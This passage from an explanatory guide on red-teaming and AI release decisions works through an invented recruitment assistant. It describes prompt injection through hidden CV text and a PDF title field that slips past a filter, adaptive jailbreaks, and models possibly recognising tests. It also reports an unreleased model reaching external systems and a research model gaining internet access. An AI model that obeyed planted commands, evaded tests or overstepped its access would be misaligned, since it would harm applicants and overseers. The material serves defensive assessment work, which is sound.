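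For these reasons, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair instead of a single test, and Majumdar and colleagues want testers to check that each repair has not created a new problem. In the 1,600-trial design, the company would rerun all the trials after changing the filter, including the honest CVs that passed the first time. It would also have to set a limit on false alarms before it saw the results. Otherwise, the security team could tighten the filter until no attack got through and count the campaign as a success, however many honest CVs the filter flagged.

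### What to record

The record should include what the testers tried as well as what they found. CSET warns that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remains, and that people often treat its results as a guarantee. A customer or a regulator can learn more from "Two testers who knew how the filter worked spent ten days on it and found no way past it" than from "The filter is secure", which claims too much, particularly if the record also includes how many legitimate CVs the filter rejected.

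When an attack fails, testers need to explain why. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for defending against planted instructions, describes an attempt to break the defence with adaptive attack software. The software received no useful feedback, so it could not improve its attacks. The researchers therefore did not count the failed attack as evidence that the defence was robust, and limited their claims to fixed attacks. The recruitment company should do the same if, for example, its testers' CVs never reached the model because the parser crashed.

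Some entries will stay open after the campaign because many AI weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues advise testers to treat each of these weaknesses as a class and record the specific attacks within it separately. The company would keep prompt injection open as a class and mark individual attacks as blocked once a retest confirms it. It would also list, beside the open entry, the safeguard that limits the damage when a new attack gets through, such as the recruiter's approval before any rejection goes out.

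## From attack results to a risk estimate

The testing campaign gives the recruitment company counts, such as 4 successes out of 200 planted commands. To turn such a count into a risk estimate, the company also needs to estimate how many applicants will try the attack, how many tries each will get, and how much harm a successful attack does to other people.

### What an attack success rate measures

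The attack success rate is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Four successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 2%. The same assistant can have a different rate if the test changes what counts as an attempt, what counts as a success, or how the attacks are chosen. An attempt may be one CV, a whole conversation, or a scenario in which the attacker has many tries. Success may mean that the model obeyed the command, that the CV rose in the ranking, or that another applicant lost an interview. The attacks may be a random sample of tricks from the internet or the best entries in a competition.

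Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack works better, compare unlike things or rest on poor measurements. They use statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to work out when two rates can meaningfully be compared.

Whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios can greatly affect the risk estimate. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised the tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. It is unclear from the summary which unit the rate uses. If attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 0.41% of scenarios, the model is very hard to attack. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, and each had the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed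 at least once 56% of the time.

### How retries change the rate

That 56% comes from a standard formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 2%, ten tries give an 18.3% chance of success and fifty give 63.6%.

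System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, contain some results that can be used to check the formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives success rates for planted instructions after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from an earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6, including some from a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen.

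| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates every time, although rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1. For Opus 4.6, it predicts that an attacker would reach 78.6% after about eight tries, but it took 200.

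The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose hidden commands work 4% of the time for half the company's vacancies and never for the other half. The average success rate is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 100 tries at the same vacancy succeeds is 49% on average, whereas the formula predicts 87%. Someone who keeps failing has probably picked a vacancy where the attack can't work, so further tries are likely to fail too.

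Attackers who learn from their failures can cause the opposite error. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested leading models with adaptive attacks, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt after each refusal. These attacks produced almost all the confirmed jailbreaks, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. A company that measured p with fixed templates and put it into the formula could badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who adapts. If it measured p with adaptive attacks, it could overestimate how much a hundred more tries would help the attacker.

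Measuring success after several attempts is therefore better than calculating it from one. The testers should also give their attackers realistic feedback, since a real applicant learns only whether they got an interview, perhaps weeks later.

### When every attack fails

A test with no successes does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For large n, the answer is close to

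p = 3 ÷ n

If every attack in a test fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about three divided by the number of attempts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 doctored CVs all fail, the company can say that the success rate is probably below 1%. To say that it is probably below 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but the attack success rate in such scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

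Even that bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. The rule treats the tests as a random sample of what the system will face, but attackers look for whatever the testers missed. PromptArmor says that its *FrontierBreach*, a set of simulated office tasks for testing AI agents, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on the model Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has a commercial reason to advertise this. If the claim is right, though, anyone who relied on the other benchmarks would have seen zero successes and calculated a reassuring upper bound for a model that attackers could subvert.

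### Errors in automated grading

Software usually decides whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes matter more as success becomes rarer. Suppose a grader recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly reports a share f of the failures as successes. If the true success rate is p, the reported rate will be

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a grader correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of failed ones. If the true success rate is 2%, the measured rate will be about 2.8%, which is tolerable. But if the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. In 10,000 trials, the grader would flag about 109 attacks as successful, and about 100 of those would have failed.

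The company can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

To do so, it needs good estimates of s and f, which requires people to grade a sample of trials. When successes are rare, a small error in f can badly distort the result. Checking every reported success by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Successful attacks that the grader misses are harder to deal with. If the grader detects only half of all successes, the upper bound on the success rate from 300 apparent failures rises from 1% to 2%. A grader that checks for a definite event, such as whether the email tool sent a message, is less likely to miss a success than a language model that judges whether a reply "seems compromised".

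### Comparing two developers' system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the card for Fable 5.1, published two days earlier in September 2026, report results on nearly the same collection of attacks. Gray Swan built the collection from successful entries in its public competitions, choosing those that worked on several models. Each scenario allows up to 15 attempts with these ready-made attacks, so the test includes retries but not an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

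| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the collection | 1,804 | 1,810 |
| Success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Same developer's earlier model | 6.5% (Claude Fable 5) | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Protection during the test | General misuse filters, but none made for prompt injection | A version with safeguards enabled |

This comparison is about as fair as published results from competing developers allow. The six additional attacks probably can't explain an eightfold difference, so Fable 5.1 seems to resist this collection better. However, the filters sent 23% of its test runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. The 1.0% is therefore a result for both models and the filters together. A customer who rents the model without the same filters can't assume the same result.

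The figure is also based on only five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, by Anthropic's count. If the runs were independent, that count would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.02% and 0.16%.

A single average can hide where a model is weak. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. The 0.0% figure is the most relevant to the recruitment assistant, which reads files and calls tools. That would change if the company let the assistant click through other employers' recruitment websites.

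A model's figures can also change between cards. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts at its release. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model on Gray Swan's benchmark. The newer test added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean the model had become weaker. A customer who compared Opus 5's old figure with another model's new one would have unfairly favored Opus 5.

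The choice of attacker also affects the measured success rate. OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Attacks planted in outside material succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If retries were the only difference between the two tests, a rate of 0.21% would rise to about 3% in 15 attempts, well short of Gray Swan's 8.5%. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's methods to train Astra, so the model may have learned to resist that style of attack in particular. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in real use.

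Jailbreak results are much harder to compare. OpenAI tests Astra without the finished product's safeguards, using both a fixed set of attacks and attackers who adapt over several turns. In the adaptive test, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, a strict standard suited to determined attackers. The fixed set consists of attacks that OpenAI generated to defeat its earlier models, so those models score worse on it than Astra.

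Anthropic instead reports a judgement about severity. It found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which was examined with its filters in place. These results can't be used to rank the two products, because the other developer measures how often attacks succeed against the model alone, while Anthropic reports whether anyone has bypassed the whole system with serious results.

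Scores are lower in longer conversations. On harmful requests about elections, the version of Anthropic's model without the extra filters responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single messages, but appropriately in only 90% of conversations with several turns. The two tests use different prompts and criteria, so the gap does not measure the effect of persistence exactly, but the second figure is a better guide to a chat window where applicants can keep typing.

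Both developers have since released newer models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's wider risk judgements still depend on "vibes", because Anthropic decides whether test scores are high enough to matter only after they have risen. The same complaint applies to a published attack rate if nobody explains how it is used in the risk estimate.

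### From a success rate to expected harm

The usual way to combine the missing parts is

expected harm = exposure × probability × severity

Exposure is the number of occasions in a given period on which the harm could occur. Probability is the chance of harm on each occasion, and severity is how much harm follows. AI4I warns that with millions of interactions a day, even a small success rate produces a steady stream of harmful outputs, but this is true only if enough of those interactions are attacks. If a service handles five million messages a day and one in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt, a 1% success rate produces five harmful replies a day, rather than the 50,000 it would produce if every message were an attempt.

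In an invented example, the company using the recruitment assistant receives 20,000 applications a month, and 100 of them contain hidden instructions. That rate, 0.5%, is between the rates that Zhang and colleagues found for outright commands and for hidden text of any kind. Testers estimate that each hidden instruction has a 2% chance of working. The assistant also wrongly rejects 0.3% of honest applicants through ordinary mistakes.

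| Cause | Exposure each month | Probability | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction, one try each | 100 applicants | 2% | 2 successful attackers |
| Hidden instruction, ten independent tries each | 100 applicants | 18.3% | About 18 successful attackers |
| Ordinary error | 19,900 applicants | 0.3% | About 60 wrongful rejections |

On these figures alone, ordinary errors look like by far the bigger problem. Cutting the 2% to 1% would prevent one successful attack a month, while 60 honest applicants would still lose their chance of an interview. But the comparison leaves out several factors that could change the company's priorities.

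The table has no column for severity, and its last column mixes wrongful rejections, which are harms, with successful attacks, which may harm nobody. Counting successful attackers can also understate the number of successful attacks. If the ten tries go to ten different vacancies, the company should expect 20 successful CVs from those 18 or so people, because some succeed more than once. Each of the 20 could take an interview from somebody else.

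A hidden instruction might also make the assistant reveal the records of all 20,000 applicants. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 each month, the expected number of victims is 20 a month, fewer than the 60 wrongful rejections. But the company would see no leak for years and then expose all 20,000 records at once, which it could not undo by ranking the applicants again.

Ordinary errors may fall disproportionately on one group. If 1,000 of the honest applicants have career breaks and the assistant wrongly rejects 3% of them, that group accounts for 30 of the 60 errors. Its members face about nineteen times the risk of everyone else, although the overall rate is still 0.3%. This pattern is more serious, and probably easier to fix, than 60 unrelated mistakes.

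The number of attackers is the least stable figure in the table. About 325 attackers making ten tries each would be enough to match the 60 ordinary errors, and a popular video could produce that many in a week. The ordinary error rate will probably stay near 0.3% until somebody changes the assistant or the mix of applicants shifts. The company should run the calculation with several plausible numbers of attackers and treat the result as a range.

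A safeguard against the attack can do more harm than it prevents. If a filter catches every hidden instruction but wrongly rejects one honest applicant in 1,000, it adds about 20 wrongful rejections a month, ten times the number of successful attacks in the one-try case. Sending the flagged CVs to a recruiter would avoid most of this harm but would give them about 120 more files to read.

### Scoring vulnerabilities and scoring hazards

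Companies seldom have good figures for every entry in such a table, so they often use scores instead. Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw, and on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In DREAD, an older scheme from Microsoft, assessors rate damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then combine the ratings.

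Safety engineers are more likely to use a hazard risk index. The version Khlaaf adapts from an American military standard has four severity grades, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and five likelihood grades, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A hazard's index combines the two grades, as in 2C.

In the invented example, the ordinary errors cause consequential harm to many people, so their severity is "critical" (2). They occur in 0.3% of applications, which is "occasional" (C), so their index is 2C. Successful hidden instructions affect a few people, so their severity is grade 3. In the one-try case they occur in 0.01% of applications, which is "remote" (D), so their index is 3D.

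CVSS and DREAD would not score the penalty on career breaks, because there is no vulnerability for an attacker to exploit. This is close to Khlaaf's main criticism, which is that threat scores rate individual vulnerabilities without examining the design of the whole system, and measure danger to the system rather than the harm it could cause. Khlaaf adds that the schemes lack academic rigour and give subjective results.

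The best reply is that CVSS serves a different purpose. FIRST, which maintains it, tells users that the base score measures severity, not risk. A flaw in a common PDF parser may affect thousands of companies, and a shared score helps them decide how quickly to repair it, though each must work out the consequences for itself. Khlaaf partly accepts this, agreeing that threat modelling can contribute to a larger safety assessment.

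The hazard risk index also depends on judgement. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a lost interview is "critical" or "major". The index is coarse, too. If each attacker in the example gets ten tries, the number of successful attackers rises ninefold, but the index stays at 3D because they still make up slightly less than 0.1% of applications. The result also depends on the unit. Both problems happen every month, so both are "frequent" when measured by the month instead of by the application. Khlaaf leaves the hardest part unresolved, because nobody yet has a reliable way to determine how likely many AI hazards are.

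The company can use both methods, but for different purposes. CVSS helps it decide which software flaws to repair first. The hazard risk index belongs in the joint table, where the company can use it to compare the white text with the career-break penalty. The table should also show the figures behind each grade.

Newer schemes try to describe flaws that are specific to AI. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System starts from a CVSS score and adds features of AI agents, such as how independently they act and which tools they can use. A planted instruction would score higher if the assistant could send rejections than if it could only rank applicants. This improves the scoring of prompt injection, but the scheme still starts from a vulnerability, so the career-break penalty again gets no score.

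Databases of AI flaws also provide test results. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry for a test that used long prompts to try to hijack the output of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model. The model passed 253 of 256 trials, and the entry marks this result with a green circle and a score of 98.8. The count is useful because readers can calculate the 1.2% failure rate from it and see how few trials that rate is based on. The green circle is less useful because whether three failures in 256 are acceptable depends on what the hijacked output can do.

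Severity grades for jailbreaks, such as the one behind Anthropic's finding on Fable 5.1, address this gap. SecurityWeek reports a dispute over a researcher's claim to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. An attack success rate could count the rest as successes, even though a severity grade would put them near the bottom. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and a severity grade is more convincing when the developer publishes the criteria in advance and someone outside the company applies them.

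## Deciding whether to release

In the one-try example, the recruitment company expects about 2 successful attacks and 60 wrongful rejections a month. Someone has to use both estimates to decide whether to release the assistant, release it with restrictions, or hold it back.

Attack results affect the release decision in two ways. Some attacks cause harm directly, as when white text hidden in one applicant's résumé keeps another from getting an interview. Attack results also show how far the company can rely on its safeguards. If an estimate of harm assumes that a filter works, the estimate is reliable only if the filter also stops people who are trying to get past it.

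All the results must describe the same version of the product, with the same settings. If the security team reported attack results for a strict filter and the safety team reported false alarms for a lax one, both would look good. The company should therefore set a separate limit for each harm and require a single version to meet them all. If it combined the results into one score, a system that ranked applicants fairly could pass despite leaking their records.

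### The EU Code's rules for accepting risk

Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for this decision. It applies to providers of the most capable models that have signed the Code, so it does not bind the recruitment company, but the company can borrow its structure:

1. For each systemic risk, the provider defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
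2. The provider describes the safeguards that each tier requires.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. It applies these criteria with a safety margin.
5. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The fifth step covers development and use as well as sale, so a provider can't avoid the decision by keeping a model in-house. The step also applies if the provider can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

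OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses tiers of this kind. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it with stronger safeguards, so a tier of this kind raises the standard for release without forbidding it.

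Astra has also reached the higher of the framework's two thresholds. The Code's first step would require another tier above that threshold, unless OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for EU and Californian rules already contains one.

The safety margin must allow for three risks. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The testers may have missed some of what it can do, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past. People may also circumvent, disable or subvert the safeguards. Suppose a model reaches a provider's tier by solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the provider's new model solves 42%. If outside testers usually scored the provider's earlier models ten percentage points higher than the provider did, the provider should assume 52% and treat the new model as having reached the tier.

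The recruitment company can apply a margin in the same way. Suppose it decides before testing that hidden text may cost other applicants at most 15 interviews a month. Its estimate is 2, from 100 attackers with a 2% chance each, if every success costs one other person an interview. To allow for error, it triples the number of attackers and doubles their chance of success:

300 × 4% = 12

The result is still below 15, so this risk passes.

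The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, and it lets providers express a risk estimate in words such as "moderate". As CSET points out, providers also choose how much risk to accept, but they must set the criteria in advance so that they can't adjust them when a release is due. This protection is incomplete because the Code lets providers update their frameworks if they record how and why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological or chemical weapons. Better evidence can justify a new threshold, but anyone judging the change needs to know whether the developer had already seen the model's results when it made the change.

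### A safety case for the recruitment assistant

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is what the company has observed, such as test results or logs. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

The company's main claim could be: "For the next six months, the assistant is acceptably safe for ranking English-language CVs for office and IT vacancies, provided that a recruiter approves every rejection." The time limit and conditions are part of the claim, because the tests covered nothing else. Three of the smaller claims might look like this, with invented results:

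| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text costs other applicants at most 15 interviews a month | The filter removes hidden text before the model reads the CV | 4 of 200 planted commands worked; about 100 applicants a month try | A command that the filter does not see; many more attackers |
| A career break moves a CV by at most one place | The paired CVs differ only in the break | No CV moved further in 200 pairs | A replacement model; a new kind of vacancy |
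| No rejection goes out without a recruiter's review | Ordinary software blocks the email tool until a recruiter approves | All 300 attempts to send without approval failed; recruiters changed 8% of drafts | Another route to the email tool; recruiters who approve without reading |

Suppose a security tester then puts the command in the PDF's title field. The parser passes this field to the model, but the filter checks only the text on the page. The tester submits 40 such CVs, and 30 rise to the top.

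The earlier result of 4 in 200 is still accurate for the tricks in that test. But the argument that connected it to the first claim is now false, because hidden text can reach the model without passing through the filter. If a fifth of the attackers learn the new trick, the company should expect

(20 × 75%) + (80 × 2%) = 16.6

lost interviews a month. That exceeds the limit of 15 even without a safety margin. The company has lost its support for a claim about harm to applicants, although the assistant behaves exactly as it did the day before.

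The other two claims still hold, because the career-break comparison used honest CVs and ordinary software blocks the email tool no matter what the model reads. Because the case shows which arguments rely on the filter, the company knows which claims to reopen.

The quickest repair is to make the filter check the title field too, which restores the argument until somebody finds another place the filter does not check. A sturdier repair also limits what a planted command can do. The model could extract each applicant's skills into fixed fields, and ordinary software could calculate the ranking from them. A planted command might still make the model add false skills, so a recruiter would check the skills of everyone above the cut-off against the visible CV. The first claim would then have some support even if the filter failed.

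While the developers make and retest these changes, the company could release only the chat and leave ranking to recruiters. It would first need evidence for separate claims about the chat, for example that it never shows one applicant another's records.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* is a much larger example. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, divides the argument into eight numbered claims, some with several sub-claims. For instance, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not detected is very unlikely, partly because its alignment tests found none. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the argument from the tests, just as the title field weakened the argument from the filter.

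### How OpenAI and Anthropic decided in late 2026

OpenAI reviews its strongest models before they reach the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Each stage has its own precautions:

- In research, models run in isolated environments. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.
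- Before and during staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.
- After release, safeguards also have to deal with misuse by large numbers of outsiders.

The first review comes so early because a safety case that covered only the product on sale would have missed two incidents at OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.

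OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, but they are at an early stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "aspirational" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

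The people who make the final decision are also responsible for the business. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, according to its chief executive's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A model may be capable of serious harm in the wrong hands, so the argument for releasing it depends on the filters. If the developer does not trust them enough, it no longer has grounds for release.

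Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve later models.

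The waiting period matters because pausing a release doesn't reduce risks inside the company. Anthropic's August report describes catastrophic harm from misalignment as more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use. Anthropic's staff could keep using an unreleased model, so the company needs separate grounds for allowing that use.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

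Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument for this conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it considered the evidence too weak to be confident.

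The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version contained material that the public one left out, but Anthropic had still selected and described the evidence. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments.

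Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In effect, they thought that even a misaligned model probably could not have caused a catastrophe. That reasoning weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5.1 by the time the review appeared on 20 October. A substantial rise in capability would therefore invalidate the July conclusion, whether or not anybody saw the models misbehave.

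The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the methods behind its conclusion would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if the assessment would probably have produced the same result in a dangerous case.

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high. An assessment reports "low" in 95% of cases where the risk really is low. If it also reports "low" in 70% of cases where the risk is high, the suspicion after a "low" result is

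(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.08

The result lowers the reader's suspicion only slightly, from 10% to 8%. If the assessment missed only 10% of dangerous cases, the same result would lower it to about 1%.

Examples withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers with only that version could not have made the same correction. The reviewers' lower estimate affects several parts of the case, because Anthropic argues that monitoring would probably limit the harm from misalignment that its tests had missed.

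METR had more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will automate AI research. It saw extensive non-public data besides the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Even if a developer sets a threshold in advance, people can disagree about whether a model has reached it.

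### Does a safety case only defend a decision already made?

A developer that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it. Its staff choose the claims, run the tests and decide which results matter, so they can write a persuasive case for releasing almost any model. They can do this without lying, because a team that expects its model to be safe will look harder for mistakes in bad results than in good ones.

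CSET observed in 2025 that almost no leading AI company had defined how much risk it would accept, which left each free to decide when to release. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Cotra adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught a model to do well on them.

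Independent review is one remedy, and it has affected written arguments. METR (March 2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. METR's main disagreement was that the model might notice when it was being tested, which would weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic then sent METR a revised document. METR (May 2026) also found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

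Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and lacks independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from this work.

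In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These rules can make a review more independent, but the assessors still depend on the developer for access and can't stop a release. A review published three months after the date it covers is also too late to affect decisions made in the meantime, though it can still correct the argument.

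Developers can also commit in advance to conditions under which their justification for release would no longer hold. The Code requires providers to report those that are reasonably foreseeable. Specific conditions make it harder to reinterpret bad news later. The recruitment company could explain away almost any finding if its condition were "serious new evidence of risk", so a measurable condition such as "more than 300 CVs with hidden commands in one month" would work better. Somebody who is not responsible for the release date should do the counting.

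Regulators can check the case with powers that a hired reviewer lacks. Before putting a model on the market, a provider must under the Code send the AI Office its justification and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the provider from sending only flattering examples, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples would seldom reveal a rare failure, but they can show that a test was too easy or that a grader misread the answers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further, proposing that government have the power to stop or discourage a release that could well lead to catastrophe.

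The pauses of late 2026 show that developers sometimes hold back even when it delays them and costs them money. The objection still stands, though, because the developers chose when to pause and decide when to resume. It justifies giving a developer's safety case less weight until someone else has tried to refute it. A safety case is still worth having, because a reviewer can challenge a written argument more easily than an executive's unexplained confidence.

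The recruitment company can apply the same remedies on a small scale. It can set its limits before testing, pay an outside tester to attack the software and challenge the safety case, and let someone other than the product manager decide whether to release. It should also record the strongest reason against release and how the decision-maker answered it.

### Deciding without access to the model

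The recruitment company rents its model, so it can't inspect the model's training or test the model without the supplier's safeguards. It can still measure ordinary harms directly. For example, it can find out whether the assistant marks candidates down for career breaks by comparing how it ranks matched CVs.

Attacks are harder to judge, because the company can't know what an applicant will discover next month. Instead of trying to estimate how often the model will obey planted commands, the company can assume that it always will, and then ask what the rest of the system would allow:

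| If the model obeyed every planted command | What limits the harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to send a rejection | Ordinary software requires a recruiter's approval | Release, and check that recruiters read the drafts |
| It asks for another applicant's record | The chat can open only the logged-in applicant's record | Release, and keep testing the access rule |
| It ranks the attacker first | Nothing outside the model | Hold back until the company adds a control |

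With 100 attackers a month, the third row could mean up to 100 lost interviews, far above the limit of 15. The company should not rely on the supplier's published attack rates in place of a control it could build itself. Those rates might suggest a much lower number, but they come from other tasks.

An employer that licenses the assistant knows even less, because it can't see the parser or the scoring instruction either. It should ask for the company's safety case, including the conditions the case covers and the reasons that would defeat it. If the case covers only office and IT posts, it gives the employer no grounds for using the assistant to hire nurses, however good the tests were.

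The employer can then run the assistant on vacancies it has already filled, without acting on the results. If the assistant would have dropped 6 of the 60 people recruiters shortlisted, reading those 6 CVs may show that it misses a local qualification or misreads a common template. The recruiters may have been wrong, so a person should examine each disagreement before blaming the assistant. Old applications may contain few attacks, so the employer should add some CVs doctored to include them, if its contract permits.

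If the trial goes well, the employer could begin with a few vacancies and keep its manual process ready. The employer's approval should lapse when the provider replaces the model or changes the scoring instruction, and the contract should require the provider to give notice of either change. If the provider won't share its conditions or permit any testing, the employer can decide not to use the assistant, or limit it to tasks where a wrong answer is easy to notice and correct, such as answering questions about interview dates.

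## Who is told what, and what is withheld

Employers that can't inspect the assistant have to rely on documents, as do the officials and outside testers who check it. These documents all draw on the same test record. In this invented example, the company found that 4 of 200 planted commands worked, 30 of 40 commands hidden in a PDF's title field worked, and no career break moved a CV by more than one place. The company has to decide how much of this to tell each audience. Employers need enough detail to use the assistant safely, but applicants could use the same detail to cheat it.

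### Customers and deployers

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. For hiring systems, this duty starts on 2 December 2027. The instructions must cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and the deployer can expect, with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them
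- risks that could arise from intended use or foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people
- how to interpret the output, and what human oversight the system needs

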